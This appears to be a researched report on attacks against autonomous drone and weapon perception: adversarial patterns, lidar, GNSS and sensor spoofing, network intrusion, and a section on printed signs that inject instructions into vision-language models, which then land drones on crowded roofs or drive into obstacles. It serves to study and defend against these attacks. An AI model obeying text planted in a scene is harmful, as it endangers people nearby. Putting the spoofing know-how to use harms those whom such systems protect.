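Xie and colleagues also tested three published defences that raise an alarm when parts of the perception system give conflicting results or behave oddly. They tested each defence against patterns designed to evade it.

PercepGuard checks whether the shape and movement of the box over the last ten frames fit a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases with the ordinary patterns, but in 2.8 per cent after the team recomputed the patterns to give the small box human proportions.

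VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and checks whether the person's pose changes plausibly. Its alarm rate dropped from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent once the patterns also targeted the models used for these two checks. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm in 66.3 per cent of cases, so VOGUES could not distinguish an attack from normal umbrella use.

VisionGuard checks the drone's motion for sudden changes. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every threshold the team tried, because the box shrank smoothly and the drone moved as if the person were walking away.

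Adapting the patterns to the defences lowered their success rates by at most about ten percentage points, and one pattern's rate rose. All three defences rely on the camera image or on movements that result from it, so someone who controls a large part of the image can influence both of the things being compared.

An independent range measurement would not have this weakness. In the earlier example, a laser or radar rangefinder would measure 8 metres where the drone's software calculates 10. That discrepancy is far larger than the 0.5 to 5 per cent error in Scaleout's single-frame measurements, so a simple comparison should detect it. A printed pattern cannot change the rangefinder's reading, though a signal attack might. Xie and colleagues did not test this defence, so the argument that it would work against the umbrella is based on geometry.

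### Signs that redirect a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and written instructions as input and answers in words. Because it can read text in the scene, it may treat a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used this to redirect drones and cars. They had a language model propose short phrases, tried them on the target model and then optimised wording and colours together. The attack is black-box but assumes that the attacker knows the system's standing instructions and can query the same model beforehand.

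The team tested three tasks. In the landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded roof. In the driving task, a car decides what to do next, for example when pedestrians are crossing in front of it. In the tracking task, a drone looks for a particular police car, and the attacker has labelled a different car. The table gives the share of new images for which the model returned the attacker's chosen answer.

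| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL, an open model, often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, as the columns without a sign show. In driving, the sign raised its rate of wrong answers by only about 18 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

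The sign's wording had more effect than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8 per cent on the images used to design the sign.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a closed loop in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. To test printed signs, they placed an obstacle in front of a small robot car and scored the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 4.3 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.8 per cent with a sign on the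 obstacle and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside it. One of the model's written explanations mentioned the risk of a collision, but the model still gave the command.

Burbano and colleagues say the attack is impossible against simpler recognition networks. Words on a truck might shift the scores of a detector like Scaleout's, as any other marking might, but could not act as an order. The radar-guided Phalanx doesn't read text either. A weapon would be vulnerable if it used a vision-language model to choose or confirm its target. The tracking task is the closest example, because an ordinary detector proposes vehicles and the language model then selects the one that fits the description. Scout AI's system could be vulnerable if its large models receive camera images as well as typed commands.

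The paper proposes several defences, including filters that find text in the image and training that makes models less likely to follow it, but does not measure how well any of them work. It warns that removing text would prevent a self-driving car from following the sign of a person directing traffic. A weapon has less reason to follow directions from strangers, but a filter that removed all text could also remove the word "ambulance" from the side of a vehicle.

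### Vehicles and people seen from the air

A pattern on a vehicle roof has to work from much farther away than an umbrella. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof patterns using only colours their printer could reproduce and details coarse enough for an aerial camera to resolve. They tested the patterns in simulation on a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When seen from almost directly above, the pattern succeeded in 69.1 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18.2 per cent at 30 to 40 metres and 3.6 per cent above 50 metres. It never worked when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

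The patterns barely affected detectors that draw boxes, as Scaleout's does. The optimised patterns hid 2.9 to 6.8 per cent of vehicles from the four detectors tested, while unoptimised control patterns of the same size hid 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. The optimised design added at most 2.6 percentage points. A success rate reported without such a control may mostly measure the effect of covering part of the roof.

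Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attribute the effect of their patches mainly to the optimised pattern, but their figures suggest that covering the roof matters more. Their detector had an average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, of 56.2 per cent on clean images. An optimised roof patch reduced it to 6.0 per cent, and a random one to 20.0 per cent. The random patch therefore caused roughly seven tenths of the loss that the optimised patch did.

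In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips placed around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a sheet on its roof did. With printed patterns, the roof sheet had the larger effect. In footage from a building about 40 metres high, the detector's average confidence was 20 to 34 per cent of normal for cars with a roof sheet, and 43 or 75 per cent for cars surrounded by strips. The roof sheet was less reliable when filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, where average confidence was 21 per cent of normal in one shaded test but 75 per cent in a sunny one. These averages do not show how many cars the detector missed. Woo and Lee cite an earlier publication for the printed results, so these may not be new measurements.

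Shrestha and colleagues had less success with printing. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without the pattern, at distances equivalent to real heights of about 21 to 49 metres. The pattern succeeded in none of the 21 usable pairs. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of no successes in 21 attempts would be (1 − 0.133)^21, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the test cannot exclude the 12.1 per cent that the simulation predicted. The only success came in a photograph taken from closer up, outside the height range of the simulation.

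The same paper suggests why published pictures of vanishing vehicles can mislead. When the team computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, the vehicle disappeared from the network's output in all of them. A single printable pattern intended for all vehicles and heights succeeded in 10 of the 24. The lower figure is the relevant one for hiding a real truck, because the person hiding it cannot know in advance which image the drone will take.

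In an older RAND Corporation test, the camera was much higher. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, fixed printed patterns to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which the patterns worked as intended. In digital tests, the larger pattern had reduced one detector's average precision from 0.45 to zero.

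They concluded that the real-world danger may be overstated, but their patterns were poorly suited to the task. One was computed to cover a square 48 metres wide in satellite images, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth cancelled its effect. Even a better design would have had few pixels to work with, because the sheet would be about ten pixels wide at that height with the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples.

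Aircraft vary more in size than cars. Shrestha and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found that a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one. Lu's team therefore scaled each patch to the size of the aircraft.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing patterns computed to hide people from detectors, in colours taken from military camouflage. In digital tests, the pattern hid people from the detector it was made for in 93.0 per cent of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66.1 per cent and from YOLOv3 in 40.3 per cent. The team then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film a person wearing them. They report strong effects on five detectors, but describe no comparison with ordinary clothes. In the simulated training views, the camera was at most 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the design suits a low drone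 some distance away better than one overhead.

Two other camouflage studies do not extend to full-size vehicles or uniforms. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests camouflage that covers an entire car, in a driving simulator and on 1:24 scale models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a fixed palette close to existing camouflage but explicitly does not claim physical stealth.

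One way to defend a detector is to train it to withstand patterns. *ARMOR* (2026) tests this digitally on aerial images of a side street, with roof patterns designed by an attacker who knows the defence. In the sample images, the hardened detector still found the cars, with an average confidence of 0.62. With the other defences shown, confidence fell below the usual threshold of 0.50 and nothing was detected. But the training and test images came from the same street, so the detector might do worse elsewhere.

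Other defences look for the pattern itself, often by searching for areas with unusually sharp changes in brightness. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable patterns would be harder to find this way because they contain less fine detail, but haven't tested this.

### Patterns for thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures heat radiation, which depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity (how strongly it radiates compared with a perfect radiator). A pattern made only of visible colour differences may not show up at all, so attackers use heat sources, insulation, or materials such as bare metal that radiate weakly and look cold. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) traces this work from a board of light bulbs in 2021 to vests with aerogel insulation in 2022. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person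 Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes another method, clothes with carbon heaters.

Thermal cameras have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so fine stripes and grids blur together at a distance, as *AdvDyn* (2026) points out. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) avoids this problem by using cold patches with smooth, simple shapes. In physical experiments, these hid pedestrians from thermal detectors in 92.59 per cent of cases. Defences that try to restore the original image before detection also had difficulty removing the patches, probably because a smooth cold area resembles ordinary variation in a thermal image. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier studies for evaluating their patches inconsistently and proposes standard measures, so it would be unwise to rank this result against other thermal attacks.

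The surroundings also limit how well thermal patterns work. The ground warms and cools during the day, so a patch that stands out at noon may blend in at dawn. *AdvDyn* proposes a patch with adjustable emissivity to follow these changes. Unlike a printed sheet, this patch would need control equipment.

Adding a thermal imager to a camera helps less if one object can fool both. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a vehicle patch made from a library of industrial materials, such as metals and coatings, with known colour and emissivity. Each piece therefore has a predictable appearance to both sensors, and the patch can make them fail together.

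### How close the tests come to a weapon in flight

| Study | Most realistic test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Commercial drones in flight, from 2 to 12 m | Crash rates of 0, 60 and 80% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated landing in a closed loop; printed signs in front of a robot car | 92% in simulation; 42 to 93% with printed signs |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse* | Physical cold patches on people | 92.59% |
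| Yan and colleagues | Printed clothing, filmed from a drone | Strong effect reported; 93.0% in digital tests |
| Woo and Lee | Printed patterns on and around cars, from about 40 and 60 m | Average confidence at 20 to 75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Printed patterns on model vehicles, equivalent to 21 to 49 m | No successes in 21 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Printed patterns on a Jeep, mostly from about 120 m | No successful frame |

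Success rates did not always fall as tests became more realistic, because the distance changed as well. The umbrella trials started within 12 metres, where a large pattern fills much of the image. The roof patterns had to work at 20 metres or more, where they were often too small. In the closed loop, each metre the drone advanced made the umbrella larger in the image and the pattern more effective.

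A strike drone also approaches its target, so a roof pattern that is useless at 300 metres may start to work near the end of the flight. At Scaleout's speed of 20 metres per second, a pattern that becomes effective at 30 metres has about a second and a half before impact. Hiding the truck from the detector at that point might not save it, because a drone like Scaleout's continues to the last stored position. To protect the truck, the pattern would have to work before the drone selects a target, or make the tracker follow something else.

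## Experiments with false signals sent to sensors

A false signal can reach much farther than a roof pattern, which fails at a distance because it covers too few pixels. The attacker chooses how strongly to transmit, but the signal has to enter the right sensor at the right moment, which is harder with some sensors than others. In outdoor tests, researchers took over a drone's satellite receiver from 620 metres away, but projected light fooled a camera from only about four metres. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu et al., 2022) rates satellite-navigation spoofing as more mature than attacks on other sensors. Nearly all the tests used civilian drones and cars, which lack some of the protection found on military equipment.

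### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy until the two match. The size of the shift gives the travel time, from which the receiver calculates the distance. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so a false signal delayed by that much makes the satellite seem about 30 metres farther away. An attacker who controls the apparent delays of all the satellites can therefore choose the position that the receiver calculates.

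In a review of drone research, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace drones' vulnerability to two properties of satellite navigation signals. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise, so even a low-power jammer can disrupt reception up to 30 kilometres away. The codes in civil signals are also public, and a receiver has difficulty telling a well-made copy from the original. Jamming mostly adds random error or leaves the drone without a position, while spoofing adds a systematic error and the receiver continues to report a plausible position.

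Military receivers can use encrypted codes, such as the American M-code, which an attacker cannot simply forge. An attacker can still record the genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay, and Zeng and colleagues describe a more elaborate version aimed at encrypted signals. Military receivers can also use an array of antennas to suppress signals from the direction of a jammer. The US Gray Eagle drone carries such an array, but small drones often lack the space and power for it.

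The best-known spoofing test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) report in *Drone Hack* that their University of Texas team placed a purpose-built transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres from a small helicopter drone. The drone was hovering automatically about 18 metres above the ground. The false signals closely matched the genuine ones but were stronger, so the receiver began to follow them. The team then made the reported position drift, and the autopilot moved the drone the other way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the receiver falsely showed the drone rising, so the autopilot drove it towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

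The drone measured its height with an altimeter, but its software also used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict the height between altimeter readings. The false speed therefore affected the height estimate, even though the altimeter was supposed to provide height independently of satellite navigation.

Shepard and colleagues found it much easier to crash a drone than to steer it. The attack breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, so the attacker has to take over the steering. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, and predicting how the autopilot will respond and where it has been directed to fly. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) analyses these problems at greater length.

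Ten years after the White Sands test, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tested popular drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber. The drones remained vulnerable, but taking full control still required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time. The equipment has become easier to obtain. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a transmitter like theirs from scratch with a year's work. According to Zeng and colleagues, cheap programmable radios can now generate interference that severely disrupts the receivers on commercial drones.

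Recent research concentrates on attacks that avoid detection. A drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes provide a rough check on its satellite position, but their errors accumulate, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement. An attacker can keep the false movement within that tolerance. One method that Zeng and colleagues review turned a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees in 670 seconds without triggering an alarm. A drone that flew another 10 kilometres on the wrong heading would end up about 200 metres off course. In a test with a road vehicle, another method produced an error of 157 metres within 100 seconds.

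More sophisticated navigation software does not necessarily protect a drone from GPS spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes attacks on a drone whose neural network steers it towards a goal and around obstacles. The attacks remained feasible even when the false position errors had to stay small enough to pass the autopilot's spoofing check.

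A false position matters mainly before and between detections for a weapon that finds targets by camera, because a drone can steer by the image once the target is in view. An error of 157 metres could send the weapon to search the wrong area, and would shift the coordinates of every target it stored.

### Light and interference in a camera

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) uses lens flare to project a false picture over a real object in a camera's view without putting the projector in front of the object. When strong light enters a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the image sensor as pale shapes, which photographers call ghosts. A projector off to one side can place a crude picture inside a ghost. Automatic exposure helps the attacker, because the camera responds to the bright light by darkening the rest of the scene.

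The ghost becomes less detailed with distance because the number of projected pixels in it falls with the square of the distance, from a grid of 32 by 32 at one metre to 16 by 16 at two. At 100 metres, the same equipment would fit about a tenth of a pixel into the ghost, which would be a patch of uniform colour.

Man and colleagues first projected shrunken pictures of traffic signs. A classifier recognised the intended sign in 41 per cent of attempts at one metre and 10 per cent at five metres. Attempts to turn one real sign into another succeeded 33 per cent of the time at one metre and never at five. The team also computed white-box patterns from the classifier's own weights, allowing for how the projector and camera distort colour and brightness. Success rates rose with these patterns, to 100 per cent in some conditions.

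Outdoors, the team put the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector about four metres away. The white-box patterns never worked at noon, when sunlight overwhelmed the projector. They caused the classifier to misidentify one sign as another in 51 per cent of attempts at dusk and 42.9 per cent at night. The classifier distinguished only eight types of sign, and the team assumed that a detector had already picked out the part of the image containing the ghost.

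The attack also requires the ghost to cover the object almost completely, so the projector must follow every movement of the camera. A drone flying at Scaleout's 20 metres per second crosses the last five metres in a quarter of a second, or about seven frames. GhostImage would therefore suit a fixed camera at a checkpoint better than an approaching munition. In a laboratory test with a home security camera, it changed the labels of all six images.

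Blinding a camera takes less precision. In *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023), Abrar and Hariri shone a wide laser beam at the depth camera of a small robot car to disrupt the car's braking in front of obstacles. Blinding is a form of jamming, since the attacker removes information without choosing what replaces it. Man and colleagues consider such attacks easy to detect because the image is obviously abnormal.

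Radio interference can reach a camera without passing through the lens. Each pixel's value is a small voltage until the camera's converter turns it into a number. The wiring before the converter can act as an antenna, and the converter cannot separate the voltage picked up by the wiring from the pixel's own, so the interference becomes part of the image. Interference could in principle corrupt an image even with the lens covered, but producing a recognisable vehicle this way would require control over the values of many pixels in sequence.

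*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) demonstrates a related attack on lidar. Radio interference disturbed the circuit that receives the light, the sensors that monitor the device and the parts that steer the beam, even though manufacturers strictly test lidars for resistance to interference. A filter that blocks false laser light would not help against this attack.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives a tenth of a microsecond before the real echo, the object appears 15 metres closer than it is. The attacker can send many timed pulses to create a set of points that resembles an object, and can also hide a real object by overwriting its echoes.

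In 2019 Cao and colleagues used false sensor signals to try to make Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detect an obstacle that was not there. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) says the software's machine-learning detector made this difficult, because a random cluster of false points did not look enough like a vehicle. Cao's team therefore computed how to arrange the points, and reported a success rate of 75 per cent. The false obstacle appeared two to eight metres in front of the car, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

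The attacks have since become much stronger. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported reliably injecting at most 200 points into an older lidar. By 2025, according to the summary in *SLAMSpoof*, the strongest injection attack could overwrite about 7,000 points, or 99 per cent of those across 83 degrees of the sensor's view.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can no longer predict when a false echo has to arrive. Some also send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the same gap, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other. They work well against attacks that insert chosen false objects, but less well against attacks that hide real ones. To hide an object, the attacker can flood the sensor with so many pulses that the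 true echoes are lost among false ones.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) presented the most realistic tests of this kind. Earlier experiments had reached at most 15 metres and mostly used stationary sensors. Sato's team attacked the lidar of a car driving towards a pedestrian at up to 60 kilometres per hour, starting the attack when the car was about 110 metres from the laser. They tested two newer lidars, only one of which had effective fingerprinting. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian at the highest speed, with and without an attack.

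| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, no attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The attack on the first lidar remained effective down to 20 metres, the distance the car would need to brake. The second lidar's results are harder to interpret because its software missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack, and the attack had no measurable effect at that range. At 50 to 60 metres, the attack reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero.

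The team then ran closed-loop tests with a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car at low speed when attacked. In another test, false echoes from a non-existent wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped until the attack ended. The wall attack requires a predictable scanning pattern, which this vehicle's older lidar had.

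False signals can also disrupt navigation. A robot can find its position by matching each lidar scan to a map it builds as it moves. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to disrupt this matching, even in cities and indoors, where walls and corners usually keep it stable. They also built a defence that compares the movement estimated from lidar with readings from the robot's motion sensors. They report that it detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting position error.

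Flooding attacks make the points almost random, so Sato and colleagues expect simple statistical checks to detect them. But detecting an attack does not restore the missing pedestrian, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the finished point cloud no longer contains enough information to recover the scene. It proposes using the full shape of the returning light, which lidars normally discard after calculating a distance. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a common set of simulated attacks, based on recordings from Waymo's cars, for comparing such defences.

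Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can produce the same false points with a laser, a specially shaped object or an ordinary object in the right place. An investigator who has only the recorded points may therefore be unable to tell whether the attacker sent a false signal to the sensor or placed an object in the scene.

### Motion sensors and radar

Most drones measure rotation with a gyroscope chip that contains a tiny mass vibrating on springs. When the drone turns, the mass moves sideways, and the chip converts that movement into a rate of turn. Sound at the resonant frequency, where the structure vibrates most easily, can shake the mass in a similar way. The chip then outputs a false rotation, and the autopilot responds as if the drone were turning. Accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, have a similar weakness.

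In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) corrupted the gyroscope data of a drone flying a circular path at a height of 30 metres, and it went into a nosedive. An existing recovery method prevented a crash but then flew the drone at 15 metres, below the 25-metre minimum in its instructions. The test measures the effect of false data after it has entered the system, so it doesn't show from how far away a loudspeaker could produce such false readings. Sound weakens with distance, and the sensor's housing may absorb much of what arrives.

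A smaller gyroscope error could affect targeting without crashing the drone. The software needs the camera's direction to calculate an object's position on the ground. If that direction is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of an object 100 metres away is off by about 1.7 metres.

Radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo and can measure speed from the change in its frequency. A transmitter that receives the radar's signal and returns an altered copy creates a false echo, which can produce a false distance or speed reading. Abrar and Hariri cite experiments by Yan and colleagues, who jammed and spoofed the radar and ultrasonic sensors of a Tesla Model S. On a radar-guided gun such as the Phalanx, a convincing false echo could register as a target. But the car experiments are weak evidence about military radar, whose designers expect opponents to interfere with it.

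### Range, aim and timing

| Sensor | Most realistic outdoor test | Distance from attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Hovering drone | 620 m | Drone forced downward; no fine control |
| Camera | Projector aimed at a camera on a car | About 4 m | 0% at noon, 51% at dusk, 42.9% at night |
| Lidar | Car driving at 60 km/h | Up to 110 m | Pedestrian missed in at least 96% of cases down to 20 m, on the lidar without effective fingerprinting |

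Radio signals spread out, so a satellite-navigation spoofer needs only rough aim, but it may also affect other receivers nearby. A laser beam has to hit a small opening. Sato and colleagues found that an ordinary camera could locate the target lidar from at most five metres, but an infrared camera could see the lidar's own laser light from 100 metres. Active sensors therefore make a weapon easier for an attacker to find than cameras do, because cameras give off no such light.

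Sato's equipment worked on a straight, flat road, and the team assumed that the attacker knew the height of the lidar. The motor turned the laser only from side to side. A drone also moves up and down and tilts as it turns, so the attacker would have to aim vertically as well as horizontally and keep correcting. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car took three seconds to cover the stretch from 70 to 20 metres where the team measured the attack, and a faster munition would leave the attacker less time.

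The timing of a false signal can matter as much as its strength. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack on satellite navigation in which the attacker waits until a vehicle is especially dependent on the signal, for instance as it leaves a tunnel. Choosing such moments raised the success rate from less than 40 per cent to about 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, a drone would be most vulnerable after a long stretch without satellite reception, when its motion sensors have drifted and it needs to re-establish its position.

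Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker can falsify only one sensor at a time, because it is hard to interfere with several on a moving vehicle. But Sato and colleagues note that an attacker could target a vehicle with several lidars by running several lasers at once. One laser may even be enough, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans and usually only one lidar covers any given direction. Sensors of different types would require the attacker to use different equipment, though Sato and colleagues do not consider current sensor fusion a sufficient defence.

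Deceiving one drone in a swarm may be enough to cause a collision. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that many defences ignore position errors below about 10 metres, because normal reception produces errors of that size. A drone flying alone can usually tolerate these errors, but drones in a swarm adjust their movements to their neighbours, so a small error in one can spread and lead to a collision.

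### Detecting a false position

The simplest defence is to look for suspiciously strong signals, but Shepard and colleagues warn that this often misses a spoofer whose signal is only slightly stronger than the satellites'. Other methods look for inconsistencies in the drone's behaviour. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a method that monitors a drone's navigation network, which continually estimates how well each possible action would serve the drone's goal. A sudden change in the pattern of these estimates can reveal a slow drift in position that checks on the raw sensor data miss.

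Researchers at East Texas A&M University tried to detect spoofing from a drone's speed and direction over time, without using any satellite-navigation data. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, reports that the team used records of 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. The attacks gave the drone either a fixed false location or one that changed over time. The team tested eight AI models on 22 flights kept out of the training data.

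The best models had already been trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of them, Chronos, used ten consecutive readings to score 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches found with the share of alarms that are correct. The test was quite small, because it covered only 22 flights and readings from the same flight resemble each other. The team has not yet run the detector on a drone in the air.

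Even a detector this good could raise mostly false alarms where spoofing is rare. Suppose it catches 97.5 per cent of spoofed stretches and wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of normal ones. If one stretch in 1,000 is spoofed, there will be about 25 false alarms for every real one. If half are spoofed, as might happen near a front line, 97.5 per cent of the alarms will be real. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on where the drone is flying.

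### Recovering after an attack

A drone that detects spoofing still needs to know where it is. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues designed a single-antenna receiver that searches for the genuine satellite signals beneath the false ones. The receiver works with the filter that many drones already use to merge satellite and motion data. It addresses only attacks on satellite navigation, whereas Dash and colleagues wanted a method that would work for attacks on different sensors.

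Their system, SpecGuard, can run as a second controller that takes over when a separate detector reports an attack. SpecGuard first uses the drone's earlier movements to estimate its true state and limit the effect of the false readings. A neural network then generates the steering commands. The team trained this network in simulation with rewards for following the mission's rules, such as staying within a permitted area, keeping above a minimum height and avoiding obstacles.

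Under attack, SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1 per cent of cases, about twice the rate of earlier methods, and prevented violations of the mission's rules in 87.5 per cent. In tests on real vehicles, it kept them within the rules in 90 per cent of cases and recovered them in more than 90 per cent, but used up to 15 per cent more computing. The second controller reached a safe state three times faster than a version that controlled the vehicle all the time.

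These results cover only attacks on one sensor at a time. Dash and colleagues also excluded sophisticated lidar and radar spoofing and projected light, which they regard as threats to cars rather than to the drones and rovers they studied. SpecGuard can help a weapon stay inside its permitted area, but it does not check whether the object in the camera image is really a missile launcher.

Many drones respond to a suspected attack by landing. Dash and colleagues consider this unsafe, partly because the drone may land within the attacker's reach. A remote attack would then give the attacker access to the hardware.

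## Tests of entry through networks, data and updates

A false signal works only while a transmitter is in range of the sensor, but a network attacker can work from another country and finish before the weapon takes off. Public evidence on such attacks comes from security tests of real weapons, which reveal little about image recognition, and from laboratory experiments on object detectors, which involve no weapons.

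### Where an intruder could change the picture

A weapon's link to its operator carries data both ways. Scaleout's drones use their links to exchange detections, so an intruder who could pass as another drone might add a vehicle to the weapon's list of objects that the weapon's own camera has never recorded. If a person can veto the attack, the intruder could alter what that person sees on screen while leaving the weapon's list correct. Fighters have intercepted drone video in war, but interception alone changes neither the operator's screen nor the weapon's list.

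A ground station gives an intruder more options because operators prepare missions on it and may load the search area, the ranking criteria and the table of object sizes from it. If an intruder changes a vehicle's stored height from 3 metres to 4, the drone in the earlier example places it at 133 metres instead of 100. New ranking criteria would send the weapon to a different object, even with every object still correctly labelled and located.

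The programs inside an autonomous weapon pass messages to one another. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot's software into perception, navigation and control, each using the output of the one before. An intruder who can insert messages between these programs could report a radar vehicle in an empty field. A tracker that receives only bounding boxes and confidence scores would have no image to check the report against.

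The confidence scores make this worse. Suppose the intruder adds one false detection scored 0.9 for every genuine one scored 0.3, and the tracker gives the false one three times the weight. Unless the tracker's gate rejects the false reports as too far off, the average position settles three quarters of the way from the genuine position to the false one, even though the camera, the detector and its model weights still work as built.

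In a well-known 2015 demonstration of entry through internal messages, researchers remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. Neupane and colleagues attribute this to a lack of code signing, a check that software comes from its maker. Without that check, the researchers could reprogram a chip that passed instructions to parts such as the brakes and steering. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The attack shows that a distant intruder can reach a vehicle's internal messages, but because it falsified commands rather than detections, it does not show that false detections would get past the tracker.

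An update can replace the detector's weights, or the whole program, on every weapon that accepts it. Poisoned training data have a similar effect, but more slowly. In both cases the weapon may recognise everything correctly until one particular object comes into view.

### What testers did to American weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security tests that the Pentagon ran on its weapons late in their development, between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all the major programmes tested, testers found flaws that could keep the weapon from completing its mission.

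Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

The test teams mostly needed only simple methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Others looked up the default passwords for commercial software on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them after installation. One system limited each user's rights but sent internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. A Pentagon test official told GAO that break-in times are a poor measure of security, since a determined opponent can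 spend months trying to break in.

Operators often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed without explanation. A third system detected the intrusion, but its warning light was always red, so the crew had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read. An investigator could later find these logs, but the crew would describe the event as an ordinary fault.

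One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the rest to take control of the system again.

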